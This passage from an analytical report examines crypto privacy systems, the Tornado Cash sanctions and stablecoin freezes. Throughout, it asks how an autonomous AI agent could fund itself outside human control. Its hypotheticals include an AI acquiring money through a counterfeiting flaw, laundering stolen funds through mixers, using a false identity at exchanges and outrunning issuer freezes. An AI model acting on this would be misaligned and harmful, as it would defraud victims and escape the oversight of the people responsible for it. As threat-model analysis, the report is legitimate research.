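An AI able to find such a flaw could have acquired money without an employer, a customer or an obvious victim. Nobody would have reported the coins missing, as they would coins stolen from a smart contract. Zcash's "turnstile" would have limited the gain, because it lets no more coins leave a pool than the pool's recorded balance. A counterfeiter could have cashed out only by using up other people's coins, leaving none for the last holders to withdraw.

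The episode also shows a risk of keeping savings in a privacy coin. In the 24 hours after Wilcox and colleagues published their statement, Zcash's coin fell about 16%, adjusted for its usual relationship to bitcoin. Cha and colleagues caution that the statement may not have caused the drop, since the price had already fallen about 13% on the same measure the day before.

### Proving that coins are clean

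Tornado Cash accepts both stolen and legitimate coins. Two newer systems on Ethereum, Railgun and Privacy Pools, are designed to let honest users separate themselves from thieves without revealing which deposit was theirs. In 2025, Railgun handled 70% of the three systems' transactions, Tornado Cash 25% and Privacy Pools 5%, according to *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026).

Railgun works much like Zcash's shielded pool, but it accepts many tokens. It checks each deposit against a list of addresses connected to hacks, scams or sanctions. If the depositor's address is on the list, the money can only go back to where it came from. Users whose deposits pass the check can later prove to an exchange that they passed, without revealing their other transactions.

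Privacy Pools accepts every deposit and checks them at withdrawal. An outside provider publishes a list of approved deposits, and anyone withdrawing must prove that their commitment is on that list, in addition to the usual proof that it is on the full list. If the pool has 1,000 deposits and the provider excludes 50, an honest user's withdrawal could have come from any of 950 deposits instead of 1,000, which reduces their anonymity by less than a tenth of a bit.

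An AI with clean funds could probably pass both checks, because they depend on the coins' history and don't require the holder to be human or to give a name. If an agent earned $200 from blog posts and its customer paid from an address with no known connection to crime, the agent's deposit would qualify on the same terms as a person's. The providers could exclude AI agents, but they would first have to know which addresses belong to agents.

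An AI that lived by theft would have more trouble, at least once somebody had noticed the theft and listed the address. Railgun checks funds on entry, so it can catch only thefts that are already on the list, while Privacy Pools checks them on exit, which gives providers until the withdrawal to discover a theft. Wu and Bear point out that users of both systems depend on the providers to be accurate and not to block people unfairly.

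Passing the check also isn't enough for an AI to open an exchange account, because an exchange may accept the proof as evidence that the money is clean and still ask for a passport.

### How private is Railgun?

Guo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Anonymity Gap*, measured how much an observer can deduce about withdrawals from Railgun and a similar system, Hinkal, by logic alone. For each withdrawal, they listed every address that had made an earlier deposit, then removed those that could not have supplied the money. The most useful clue was the type of token, because a withdrawal of one token cannot have come from deposits that could only have led to other tokens.

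This reduced the average anonymity set by between 40.1% and 59.0% on the four blockchains where Railgun operates. Halving a set removes only one bit of anonymity, so the average loss is smaller than it sounds. Some users fared much worse. Of 186,356 withdrawals from the two systems, 3,679 had ten or fewer possible source addresses, and 1,228 had just one.

Huseynov and colleagues also used less certain clues, such as direct payments between depositors and withdrawers. They uniquely linked 17.65% of the Railgun withdrawals they studied, all of which were in ether on Ethereum. They also looked for deposits that added up to the amount of a later withdrawal. For example, if someone deposits 1.317 and 2.406 ether and 3.723 ether is withdrawn soon afterwards, those deposits become more likely sources. This matching reduced the median withdrawal's anonymity by 3.42 bits, equivalent to dividing the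 number of possible sources by about 11.

Some of the links in the 17.65% will be wrong, because Huseynov and colleagues used only public blockchain data and had no seized records to check against. Some of the correct links don't show carelessness by users, because Railgun's own screening had forced 710 of the withdrawals back to the address that made the deposit.

Both results suggest that most Railgun withdrawals can't be traced to one source with public data. But an AI that made hundreds of withdrawals would risk being traced each time, and a single link might be enough to connect its wallet to its host.

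### Exchanges, European rules and trading volume

Exchanges can avoid the work of tracing a privacy coin by refusing to trade it. Binance, the largest exchange, dropped Monero in February 2024, and Kraken stopped offering it to customers in the European Economic Area later that year.

From 10 July 2027, the European Union's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation will bar banks and cryptocurrency companies from keeping accounts that let customers anonymize transactions, including through privacy coins. The ban's effect on Zcash is less clear than its effect on Monero, because an exchange can handle Zcash using only transparent addresses.

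The ban applies to companies and their accounts. It does not stop a person or a program from holding Monero with its own private key, and Monero's network still processes payments. But an AI loses an easy way to convert money into and out of Monero. Nearly all the agent payments counted so far are in stablecoins, so an agent that wanted to use Monero would have to find somebody to swap with. The stablecoin half of that swap would be recorded on a public ledger.

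Large swaps would also be difficult because most Monero is not for sale on any given day. Its total value of $6.32 billion is the price multiplied by all the coins in existence. If $50 million worth were traded in a day, a $10 million order would be a fifth of that, enough to move the price and attract attention, while a $200 order would make no difference.

The privacy a pool provides is also limited by its size. Railgun held about $80 million in July 2026, so a user who deposited $10 million would then own roughly a ninth of the pool. Institutions could make these pools larger, but they have barely used them. Wu and Bear cite an analysis of $1.22 trillion in institutional stablecoin transfers over two years, in which about $160 million (0.013%) went into privacy systems.

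## What the sanctions on Tornado Cash changed

On 8 August 2022 OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, added Tornado Cash to its list of blocked parties, which made it illegal for people and companies in the United States to use the mixer. OFAC had previously listed companies, individuals and one other mixer. This time it targeted a set of smart contracts that nobody could alter or switch off, because the developers had given up that power in 2020.

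Several research groups have measured how users, thieves and the operators of Ethereum responded to the sanctions. Their results are the closest thing to an experiment on whether a government can restrict a payment system that has no manager it can give orders to.

### From the designation to the delisting

The listing covered the mixer's website, the addresses of its pools and its relayer service. *Treasury Sanctions Tornado Cash and Turns Up Heat on Mixers*, a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls it OFAC's first designation of a "non-entity software protocol". According to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*, the designation was immediately controversial for that reason, and OFAC later revised it.

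Treasury said that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash since 2019. That appears to be nearly everything deposited before the designation. In *Evasion Under Blockchain Sanctions*, Liu, Ryan and colleagues (2026) count 3.49 million ether in deposits by then, about $7 billion at $2,000 per ether. A Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study, which Wu and Bear cite, estimated that about 70% of the volume was not illicit.

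Within days, Dutch police arrested one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, in Amsterdam. The main website went offline, and some exchanges began blocking payments connected to the pools.

Six Ethereum users sued the Treasury a month later. Their case, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, depended largely on the meaning of "property", because the law behind the sanctions lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest. In August 2023 a federal court in Texas ruled for the Treasury. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), another law firm, attributes this to the court's traditional deference to OFAC's broad reading of the law.

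The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in November 2024. As Foley & Lardner's *Tornado Cash and the Legality of Mixers* explains, the court held that property must be "capable of being owned" and that nobody owns or controls an immutable contract. This reasoning may not protect a contract whose owner can still change it.

OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025. The following month, the Texas court to which the case had returned barred the Treasury from enforcing the old designation.

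Americans may use Tornado Cash again, but courts have convicted two of its developers. A Dutch court sentenced Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering in May 2024, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, a co-founder, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions, and a retrial is due in April 2027.

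### Why estimates of the fall range from 48% to 97%

Everyone who has counted the transactions agrees that use fell sharply in the week of the designation. The percentages differ a good deal, though. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, looked at three blockchains, while the other figures below are for Ethereum alone:

| Study | What the researchers counted | Comparison | Fall |
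|---|---|---|---|
| Brownworth and colleagues | Weekly transactions | January 2020 to the designation, against the designation to December 2023 | 72% |
| Liu and colleagues | Ether deposited | 966 days before, against 957 days after | 71% |
| Cristodaro and colleagues | Weekly transactions | Before, against one month after | Over 90% |
| Wu and Bear | Daily transactions on the original Tornado Cash | Immediate effect | 97% |
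| Wu and Bear | Daily transactions on all Ethereum privacy services | Whole period before, against the sanctions period | 48% |

Much of the gap between 72% and 90% comes from the choice of starting level. Brownworth and colleagues, the New York Fed group, counted an average of 1,184 deposits a week before the designation and 307 after it, a fall of 74%. Withdrawals fell by 69%. Cristodaro and colleagues put the earlier level on Ethereum at more than 3,800 deposits a week. A drop from 3,800 to 307 would be a fall of 92%.

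The figure of 3,800 deposits a week can't be an average for January 2020 to August 2022, although the Zurich group describes it as one. It would imply more than 500,000 deposits in that period, and the group's own table has only about 202,000 up to June 2025. The figure was probably the level during a busy stretch. Averages over longer periods show a smaller fall in deposits because they include the mixer's quiet early months.

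Wu and Bear's 48% is lower because it also covers competing services. Some users moved to Railgun, which handled 13% of these transactions in 2022 and later became the largest service. Others seem to have stopped using privacy services, since the total would not have changed if everyone had just switched.

It is harder to say how much of the fall the sanctions caused. The arrest and the loss of the website came in the same few days, so nobody can separate their effects from those of the sanctions. Competition had also been growing. By early 2022, three newer services, one of them a later version of Tornado Cash, accounted for 86% of mixer transactions on Ethereum. Cristodaro and colleagues acknowledge that a proper comparison would require a similar mixer that escaped the sanctions.

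Still, a slow loss of customers to competitors doesn't explain a collapse within weeks. Investors also reacted badly to the news, and the total value of TORN, a token whose holders vote on Tornado Cash matters outside the immutable contracts, fell by about 60% over a few days. The immediate drop in price was smaller, at 40%, when an attacker seized control of the voting in May 2023.

Activity also fell by similar proportions on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, two blockchains that Cristodaro and colleagues consider less dependent on American companies. They suggest that the major wallets use the same compliance software on every blockchain, so US sanctions also affect users in other countries.

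### How much money stayed in the pools

A mixer with few transactions can still hold a lot of money, and researchers disagree on whether Tornado Cash lost most of its funds. Brownworth and colleagues found that three of the four ether pools held more deposits on average after the designation than before. Wu and Bear report persistent net inflows, while Cristodaro and colleagues report persistent outflows and a loss of more than two-thirds of the ether within 18 months.

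The New York Fed's result is less striking when measured in ether than when counted by pool. The three smaller pools together gained about 2,400 ether, but the 100-ether pool, which holds most of the money, lost about 4,300, so the total fell slightly. The earlier average also includes months when the pools had barely opened, which makes it easier to exceed.

Based on the balances and percentages that Liu and colleagues report, Tornado Cash held about 221,000 ether when OFAC listed it and 144,000 when OFAC removed it, a fall of roughly 35%. The Zurich group's table yields a similar balance after the removal. By June 2025, users had made 40,088 deposits and 38,794 withdrawals in the 100-ether pool, which leaves 1,294 deposits, or 129,400 ether. The other three pools bring the total to about 148,000.

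That is hard to reconcile with a loss of two-thirds. The Zurich group says the pools had held more than 200,000 ether, so such a loss would have left at most about 70,000 in early 2024. The balance would then have had to double by June 2025, while the group says money was still flowing out. A fall of about a third is the better estimate.

The inflows Wu and Bear report can be consistent with this estimate if the large withdrawals came early. Liu and colleagues found that users withdrew 1.08 million ether during the sanctions and deposited 1.01 million, so the pools shrank over the period. They also found that withdrawals surged when the news broke. Deposits could then have recovered slowly without making up for those withdrawals, and Brownworth and colleagues describe such a rebound in 2023.

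Researchers also disagree about whether use recovered after the delisting. Cristodaro and colleagues mention a limited recovery in their abstract but none in their results. Subtracting Liu and colleagues' count of deposits up to March 2025 from the Zurich group's count up to June leaves about 8,600 deposits in 90 days, or nearly 670 a week, compared with an average of a little over 300 under sanctions. The two groups may have counted differently, so this only hints that use picked up.

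More recent figures support this. CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026) puts the four pools at about $444 million in December 2026, almost the same as the $445 million that Wu and Bear give for late July 2022. At about $1,450 per ether, the price on CoinLab's site, $444 million is more than 300,000 ether. If that is right, the pools now hold more ether than they did when the sanctions began.

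A large balance in Tornado Cash may reflect stolen money rather than the return of ordinary users. In November 2026, a hacker who had stolen $270 million began sending tens of millions of dollars through the service after two months of silence (Barrington, 2026, *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash*).

### Who kept using it

Wu and Bear tried to find out who kept using Tornado Cash after the sanctions by checking where depositors got their money. The share of depositors who had received funds from an exchange, where they would normally have had to show identification, fell from about 14% before the sanctions to less than 3% afterwards. The share whose money came from addresses with no known owner rose from 76% to 95%.

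The remaining users also deposited sooner. Before the sanctions, most exchange-funded users waited more than a day between creating a wallet and making their first deposit. Afterwards, far more depositors made their first deposit within 24 hours of creating a wallet, and hardly any of them had money from an exchange. Wu and Bear think this pattern is more likely among criminals.

These figures probably exaggerate how many law-abiding people left. Exchanges had started to block payments connected with the mixer, so a cautious customer might have moved coins to a second wallet before depositing them. That customer would then have counted as "unlabelled" just for trying to keep an account from being closed. Continued use also wasn't always illegal, because OFAC's rules mostly bind Americans and companies in the United States.

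The number of depositing addresses fell too, from 39,397 before the designation to 9,175 during the sanctions. The average amount deposited per address rose from 89 ether to about 110.

Some thieves kept using Tornado Cash after the sanctions. Liu and colleagues studied 80 attacks on Ethereum services listed in a security firm's database, each with losses above $100,000. In 9 cases the victims got their money back, and in 11 the thieves kept the coins in a form that no issuer could freeze. In the other 60 the thieves laundered the money, mainly through Tornado Cash in 47 of them.

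This is the source of the 78% figure that Liu and colleagues give for Ethereum security incidents. The figure is a share of only the incidents in which thieves laundered the money. As a share of all 80 incidents, it would be 59%.

There is also no comparable figure from before August 2022. If thieves had used Tornado Cash in 95% of laundering cases until then, a drop to 78% would suggest that the sanctions deterred some of them. If they had used it in 60%, the sanctions would look ineffective or even counterproductive. Liu and colleagues describe the effect on attackers as limited, but a single percentage can't establish that.

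A rough calculation suggests that criminals did not increase their total use of Tornado Cash during the sanctions. If 30% of deposits before the designation were illicit, as the St. Louis estimate implies, criminals had deposited about 1.05 million ether. Deposits from all users during the sanctions came to 1.01 million, so even if all of them were illicit, criminals mixed slightly less than before. The sanctions may not have caused the drop, because how much criminals mix also depends on how much they steal.

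Some thieves used Tornado Cash both before and after an attack. An attacker needs a little ether for network fees before stealing anything, and buying it from an exchange would usually leave a record of their name. In 35 of the 71 cases where victims did not get their money back, the attacker had paid for the attack with ether withdrawn from Tornado Cash, and in 29 of those 35, the stolen money later went into the mixer.

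With so few other users, one big thief could account for most of the deposits. On 8 August 2024, a single attacker deposited 14,509 of the 14,582 ether that went into the pools. On the two other busiest days of the sanctions period, one attacker accounted for 77% and 92% of deposits. Older deposits still provide some cover, but anyone watching for large withdrawals in the following days would have had an obvious suspect.

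### The builders who processed the payments

Ethereum's builders, the firms that assemble its blocks, could in principle have enforced the sanctions by leaving Tornado Cash transactions out.

For the first year, many block builders did not exclude Tornado Cash transactions. Brownworth and colleagues found that a growing share of blocks included them and that several large builders accepted them regularly. In late August 2023, builders responsible for 89% of blocks stopped accepting them. Nearly all the remaining transactions that the economists could attribute to a large builder went through Titan Builder, which had produced 10.6% of Ethereum's blocks since February 2023.

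The economists attribute the change to the Texas court's ruling of 17 August, which made it clearer that the sanctions applied to smart contracts. But US authorities arrested Storm on 23 August, only six days later. Weekly data can hardly separate builders' reactions to the ruling from their reactions to a developer's arrest, and the arrest may have influenced them more.

Losing 89% of builders sounds close to a shutdown, but it caused only a short delay. If willing builders produce a share *p* of blocks, and Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, the average wait is

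12 seconds ÷ *p*.

With *p* at 10.6%, a payment waits just under two minutes on average and has about a 0.4% chance of waiting more than ten. Even if *p* fell to 1%, the average wait would be 20 minutes. Block builders can stop a payment only if nearly all of them refuse it, and even then a validator who builds a block without a specialist firm could include it.

Brownworth and colleagues nevertheless call this resistance fragile because it depended so heavily on one company. They have a good point, since one more arrest or a lawyer's letter might have changed Titan's policy. But anyone can become a builder, so another firm willing to accept these transactions could have taken Titan's place.

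Money does not seem to explain which firms refused Tornado Cash transactions. Blocks containing them paid lower fees than other blocks, even other blocks made by the same builder. The economists conclude that the motive was philosophical, but they did not ask the builders. A firm might also accept these transactions because it is outside the United States, or because filtering them is a nuisance.

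Participants at later stages of adding blocks to the ledger resisted the sanctions more. The two largest proposers, who together proposed 40% of blocks in the sample, continued to propose blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions throughout, though some smaller proposers never did. None of the roughly 7,500 computers that keep copies of the ledger appears to have rejected a block for containing these transactions, which would have meant splitting off from the rest of the network.

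The builders that did refuse Tornado Cash transactions checked only for direct payments. Liu and colleagues studied one such builder, rsync-builder, which made 10.81% of the blocks in their sample and included no direct payments to or from the four ether pools. Yet it made 10.83% of the blocks containing payments from addresses whose entire balance came from Tornado Cash. Once another builder had included a user's withdrawal, rsync-builder treated the money like any other.

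### Taint without consent

Ethereum users cannot refuse an incoming payment, and somebody used this to mock or protest against the sanctions. In the two days after the designation, small sums from Tornado Cash arrived at addresses belonging to exchanges, the Ethereum Foundation and ordinary users. Liu and colleagues calculate that just 12 ether went to addresses holding at least 9 million.

Some services, including the lending service Aave, blocked their websites to anyone whose address had any contact with a sanctioned one, even people who had done nothing. The prank showed that a simple yes-or-no test for taint was unworkable.

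The problem had grown by the time of the delisting. Liu and colleagues found about 68 million addresses holding coins that could have come from Tornado Cash. In 99% of them, such coins made up less than 5% of the balance. A seller that refused all of these addresses would turn away many customers with no connection to crime, so in practice it has to decide how much taint to accept. That threshold is a policy choice, and sellers may set it differently.

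### Did the sanctions fail?

The argument that the sanctions failed is simple. OFAC's designation could not stop the contracts, which processed about $2 billion in deposits during the sanctions, and thieves were among the most conspicuous users. The courts then held that OFAC had never had the power to block the contracts.

Defenders of the sanctions can reply that switching off the contracts was never a realistic goal, and that the sanctions worked by scaring away ordinary users, which left criminals with a smaller crowd to hide in and made every coin from Tornado Cash look suspicious. A Chainalysis report, summarised in Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions’ Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds*, takes roughly this position. It concludes that sanctions on decentralised services mainly discourage use rather than stop it completely.

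The evidence fits the second view better, although the drop in users did not make withdrawals much easier to trace. If a payment was equally likely to have come from any of 39,397 addresses before the sanctions and any of 9,175 afterward, users lost about two bits of anonymity. Users of the smallest pools probably lost less, since those pools held more deposits than before. The sanctions changed how exchanges and sellers regarded the money more than they revealed whose it was.

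If about 70% of the volume was lawful, the sanctions mostly drove away people who were entitled to use Tornado Cash for privacy. Cristodaro and colleagues also point out that the sanctions stranded legitimate deposits. Whether this harm was justified depends on how much crime the sanctions prevented, which none of these researchers measured.

Nobody can stop Tornado Cash's code, and nobody can repair it either. On 6 December 2026 the Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports Ethereum's development, urged users to take their money out of Tornado Cash. According to Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, the foundation warned that today's computers can attack a cryptographic system the mixer relies on, although ordinary wallets and Ethereum itself are safe.

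The contracts pay anyone who presents a valid proof. If a weakness in the mathematics let attackers forge proofs, they could withdraw other people's deposits, and no developer could install a fix. The pools may lose more of their deposits this way than they did under OFAC's sanctions.

### Mixers with someone to arrest

Authorities have had more success closing mixers that depend on an operator. OFAC sanctioned Blender, a custodial mixer, in May 2022, and the service closed. In November 2023, OFAC sanctioned another, Sinbad, the same day American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized its website. North Korean hackers had used both mixers.

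Even so, the people behind a closed mixer may open another. In January 2025 US prosecutors announced charges against three Russians accused of running both Blender and Sinbad. If the charges are right, the group opened Sinbad within months of losing Blender.

Samourai is a more useful comparison because, like Tornado Cash, it never held its customers' coins. Its wallet software helped Bitcoin users build joint transactions, and a central server grouped the users. In April 2024 US authorities arrested the two founders and seized the server and web domain. Customers kept their bitcoin because they held their own private keys, but the mixing service stopped. The founders pleaded guilty in 2025 to conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business and received prison sentences of five and four years.

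Tornado Cash survived because its essential parts ran on Ethereum, where thousands of computers in many countries hold a copy, and because users can call the contracts without going through the website. Users' control of their own money doesn't explain its survival, since Samourai's customers had that too. The parts of Tornado Cash that had an operator were as vulnerable as those of any other service.

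Prosecutors have also kept winning against people who ran mixers in the traditional way, most recently in the Bitcoin Fog appeal that Law360 reported.

### American policy in 2026

Since the delisting, the US government has become more tolerant of mixers. In its March 2026 report to Congress, the Treasury accepted that people have lawful reasons to use them.

FinCEN (2026), a Treasury bureau, went further in October by withdrawing a 2023 proposal that would have declared cryptocurrency mixing a "primary money laundering concern". The proposal would have required financial firms to record and report payments they suspected of involving a mixer. FinCEN cited the administration's deregulatory agenda and its efforts to make the rules for digital assets "fit-for-purpose".

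The bureau withdrew a second proposal at the same time, which matters more for software that holds its own keys. It would have required financial firms to keep records, verify identities and file reports for certain transactions with "unhosted" (self-custodied) wallets, whether a person or an AI held the keys. An exchange that pays out to such a wallet now has one less reason to ask who or what controls it.

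Neither withdrawal makes laundering legal or relieves exchanges of their duty to identify their customers. Storm's retrial is still pending, so developers of privacy software can't be sure that the new tolerance extends to them. Policy could also change again. The Fifth Circuit's ruling limits what a future administration can do to immutable contracts, but it does not prevent new reporting rules for banks and exchanges.

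### An AI that nobody can prosecute

Fear of prosecution or of losing an exchange account seems to have driven most people away from Tornado Cash, even though its contracts never stopped working. Neither threat would have meant much to an AI running on its own, which could have kept calling the contracts directly throughout the sanctions.

However, a mixer's anonymity depends on its other users, and fear of prosecution can drive them away even if an AI has no such fear itself. An AI that deposited honestly earned ether in 2024 would have had fewer people to hide among, and a larger share of them would have been thieves.

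The sanctions would have least affected an AI moving small sums, because the 0.1-ether pool gained more deposits than any other while they were in force. An AI trying to move millions would have needed the 100-ether pool, where it would have had fewer users to hide among than before the sanctions.

Either one could have gotten a transaction into a block with little trouble. It would have needed only one willing builder and a few minutes' wait, and afterwards even the strict builders would have processed its payments.

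The greater risk to the AI would have come from the company renting it a server. An American host that knowingly took payment from the sanctioned pools would have risked penalties itself, so it could have refused the money or closed the account. It could have done so because of the source of the coins, without knowing that its customer was an AI.

A host can now accept such coins as long as it does not know or suspect that they are the proceeds of crime. Many hosts may still refuse them to avoid trouble. None of the studies counted how often sellers reject money from a mixer, so there is no figure for how much harder it would be for an AI to buy something.

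The threat of prosecution can also deter the person who launches an AI, even if it can't deter the AI itself. Pertsev and Storm went on trial over software they could no longer switch off. A developer who releases an agent with a wallet and no way to recall it might reasonably wonder whether prosecutors would accept "I don't control it" as a defence. The outcome of Storm's retrial may affect how many developers are willing to release such agents.

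OFAC could try to sanction an AI's wallet as well. It already lists cryptocurrency addresses, but each must be connected to a person or organisation whose property the government can block. Unlike an immutable contract, coins can be owned, but it is unclear who owns the coins in a wallet that only a program can use. If investigators found a foreign developer behind the program, OFAC could sanction the developer. If they found nobody, a court might have to decide whether money without a legal owner is property in which any foreigner has an interest.

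## Checks and freezes by exchanges and stablecoin issuers

Exchanges can refuse a deposit, and stablecoin issuers can block an address, without waiting for a court to decide who owns the coins. For an AI that holds its own keys, these companies are the closest equivalent to a bank that can refuse a transaction.

### What happens to a deposit

Suppose an AI agent has earned $5,000 in ether, holds the private key itself, and wants to sell the ether for dollars at a regulated exchange. It needs an account there, so it has to use a human's account or pass the identity check under a false name.

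Once the ether arrives, the exchange screens it for taint. Software from a tracing firm follows the coins back through the ledger and gives the deposit a risk score. The score depends on how the firm counts. Suppose the agent's wallet received 1 stolen ether, then 9 clean ones, and sent 5 to the exchange:

- If the software spreads the taint evenly, 10% of the deposit is tainted.
- If it assumes that the first coins in are the first coins out, the stolen ether makes up 20% of the deposit.
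- If it treats any contact with a theft as contamination, the whole deposit is tainted.

As with coins from Tornado Cash, each exchange has to decide how much taint it will accept.

Screening has other weaknesses besides errors in attribution. The U.S. Treasury notes that following coins from one blockchain to another requires complex guesswork, which lowers confidence in the result. Some financial firms buy several tracing tools to check one against another, but the cost deters smaller firms.

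The travel rule would also apply if the ether had come from another exchange. This rule, which FATF adapted from its standard for bank transfers, requires the sending firm to pass on details of the sender and recipient. Because the agent itself sent the ether, no firm supplies these details.

An exchange that finds a deposit suspicious can hold the money in the account while its staff ask where it came from. It may also have to report the customer to the authorities without telling the customer.

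The United States and the European Union apply these steps differently to a deposit from self-custody:

| Step | United States, 2026 | European Union, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | The exchange must know its account holder | Same |
| Screening for taint | No particular tool is compulsory, but the exchange must obey sanctions and watch for laundering | The exchange must assess the risk of the transfer |
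| Sender's details | The travel rule starts at $3,000 but covers transfers between firms, so nobody sends the details | The exchange must collect them from its customer, whatever the amount |
| Ownership of the wallet | No general duty to check | Above €1,000, the exchange must assess whether its customer controls the wallet |
| Hold | The exchange may hold the money under its own terms | The exchange must generally report a suspicious transaction before completing it |
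| Report | Usually required for suspicious transactions of $2,000 or more | Required for any amount |

The European wallet check would be the easiest step for an AI. An exchange can ask the customer to sign a message with the wallet's private key or send a small test payment, and a program can do either as well as a person. FinCEN withdrew its proposal on self-custodied wallets in October, which left the United States without a comparable check.

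None of these steps applies if the agent pays a supplier directly in ether. If the supplier later takes the ether to an exchange, the exchange will ask the supplier about it.

### How an issuer freezes tokens it does not hold

An agent that holds a stablecoin instead of ether has to deal with the issuer even if it never uses an exchange. In simplified form, a payment of *x* tokens from address *A* goes through only if

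signature(*A*) is valid, balance(*A*) ≥ *x*, and blocked(*A*) = false.

The agent's private key lets it meet the first condition, and its earlier payments and receipts determine whether it meets the second. The issuer controls the third, and can change blocked(*A*) to true by sending the contract an instruction signed with the issuer's own key. The contract then rejects the agent's payments, even though the agent still has its private key.

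Among issuers of the two largest stablecoins, Tether can stop an address from sending USDT, while Circle can stop an address from sending or receiving USDC. Daodu (2026) points out in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* that neither block affects other tokens in the same wallet. If Circle blocked the address of an agent with $900 in USDC and $100 in ether, the agent could still spend the ether but not the USDC.

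These freezes are public. EconoTimes' *Tether Blocks Five Ethereum Addresses Holding 24.35 Million USDT* (2026) describes one from 9 November, in which Tether froze all five addresses in the same Ethereum block. The largest held about 13.25 million USDT. Anyone could see the addresses and amounts on the ledger, but entries of this kind don't include a reason for the freeze.

Some issuers can also destroy frozen tokens and create the same number at another address, such as one belonging to the police or the victim. This takes the money from the holder without anyone having to find the private key.

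Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so this method doesn't work on them. But ether can still be frozen on Arbitrum, a separate network built on top of Ethereum, because Arbitrum's Security Council can make emergency changes to the network. The council froze 8,425 ether, worth about $19 million, after thieves robbed the exchange Binance in October 2026. Ethereum itself has no council with that power, so an agent's ether is harder to freeze there.

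### Tether's and Circle's record

On 23 April 2026, Tether (2026) announced that it had frozen $344 million at two addresses after several US authorities shared information about unlawful conduct. It did not say what the conduct was. The freeze brought Tether's total to more than $4.4 billion, including over $2.1 billion involving US authorities, according to yyctrader's *Tether Freezes $344M USDT in Coordination with U.S. Law Enforcement*. The company had helped with more than 2,300 cases, over 1,200 of them for US agencies. Adding the $1.57 billion it froze after the Binance theft in October would bring its total to about $6 billion, not counting any other freezes since April.

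*Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide by the law firm EMM Legal, describes what can lead to a freeze. Police may request one during an investigation, often before starting formal legal proceedings. Since December 2023, Tether has also frozen wallets connected with people and organisations on OFAC's sanctions list. It sometimes acts without a request, when monitoring software finds that an address is closely linked to illicit money. An exchange may also restrict a customer's USDT after the police contact it.

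Circle's policy is usually more restrictive. It generally blocks an address to comply with the law or a legal order. According to *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (Chowdhary, 2026), Circle blocked $823 million in the Binance freeze, and its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, said the company had worked with law enforcement on it.

Stablecoin issuers have frozen thousands of wallets, but these are a small share of all wallets. ForkLog cites a count by the tracing firm Elliptic of about 5,700 wallets blocked by the end of 2025. Tether and Circle blocked most of them. EMM Legal reports that Tether froze 4,858 addresses holding $2.24 billion over one 12-month period, an average of about $461,000 per address. Many of those freezes may have been small despite the high average, but police probably have more reason to pursue a wallet holding half a million dollars than an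 AI agent's wallet holding enough to rent a server for a week.

A freeze is also hard to undo. EMM Legal reports that only 3.6% of the addresses on Tether's block list have ever come off it, and Tether destroyed more than half of the USDT it froze in 2025. Some innocent holders may not find it worth hiring a lawyer, so the low rate doesn't show that Tether is nearly always right. An AI would have even more trouble because it is not a legal person. A human would have to claim the tokens and probably explain where they came from.

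### How quickly a freeze can happen

The Binance theft shows how fast issuers can act. *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Tether and Circle froze more than $2.3 billion within an hour of the alarm on 29 October. AsiaOne's *Binance says $3.2b in assets frozen as it probes security incident* (2026) reports that Binance announced that day that $2.54 billion was frozen. Binance later raised the figure to about $3 billion. Smaller issuers account for some of the difference. For example, Ripple froze about $40 million of its stablecoin, and World Liberty Financial froze $27 million of its own.

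An hour is fast for a bank but slow for an agent, which could sell stolen stablecoins for ether in the next Ethereum block, seconds later. A freeze after the sale would affect whoever had bought the tokens. Daodu warns that this could be an innocent person who received them in a private trade.

The case is also a poor guide to the usual delay. Binance is the world's largest exchange, and it knew which coins it had lost and where they had gone first. Someone who loses $300 to a fraudulent agent may take days to notice, and then have to persuade the police to open a case. The hour Chowdhary measured starts at the alarm, so it leaves out the time before anyone discovers the crime. A fair measure would include small thefts as well as famous ones, and would record when each theft happened, when the issuer heard about it and when the issuer blocked the address.

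If a stablecoin issuer spends a week investigating a complaint, a thief can move the money, but if it blocks the address before investigating, it will sometimes block the wrong person. The U.S. Treasury's proposed "hold law" is meant to make this choice easier.

### The GENIUS Act and the proposed "hold law"

Until recently, American issuers dealt with suspicious tokens largely according to sanctions law, court orders and their own policies. The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on 18 July 2025, sets rules for companies that issue stablecoins for payments. It takes effect no later than 18 January 2027.

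The GENIUS Act treats a licensed stablecoin issuer as a financial institution under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. Greytak and Burkhart (2026) explain in *Crypto's Dirty Money Problem* that the issuer must therefore identify its customers and comply with sanctions. It also needs the technical ability to block, freeze and reject illegal transactions, and it must obey lawful orders to freeze or destroy tokens. An order must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision, and the affected party must be able to challenge it. Foreign issuers must also be able to obey such orders if they want American exchanges to offer their stablecoins.

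A stablecoin issuer's customers are mostly the firms that buy new tokens from it or return them for dollars. Everyone else trades existing tokens, often without any contact with the issuer. An AI that received USDC from a client would therefore not face Circle's identity check, although Circle could still block the AI's address.

Greytak and Burkhart, who work for the anti-corruption group Transparency International U.S., want Congress to go further. They argue that issuers should monitor how their tokens circulate after the first sale, since they have the data to spot some kinds of crime. This would make it harder for an AI to support itself with stolen stablecoins. It could also lead issuers to mistakenly freeze the funds of more people and agents who only received the tokens later.

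Lawful orders and sanctions listings are of little help in the first hours after a theft, when the police may not have prepared the paperwork. An issuer or exchange that freezes money on suspicion risks a lawsuit if the suspicion is wrong.

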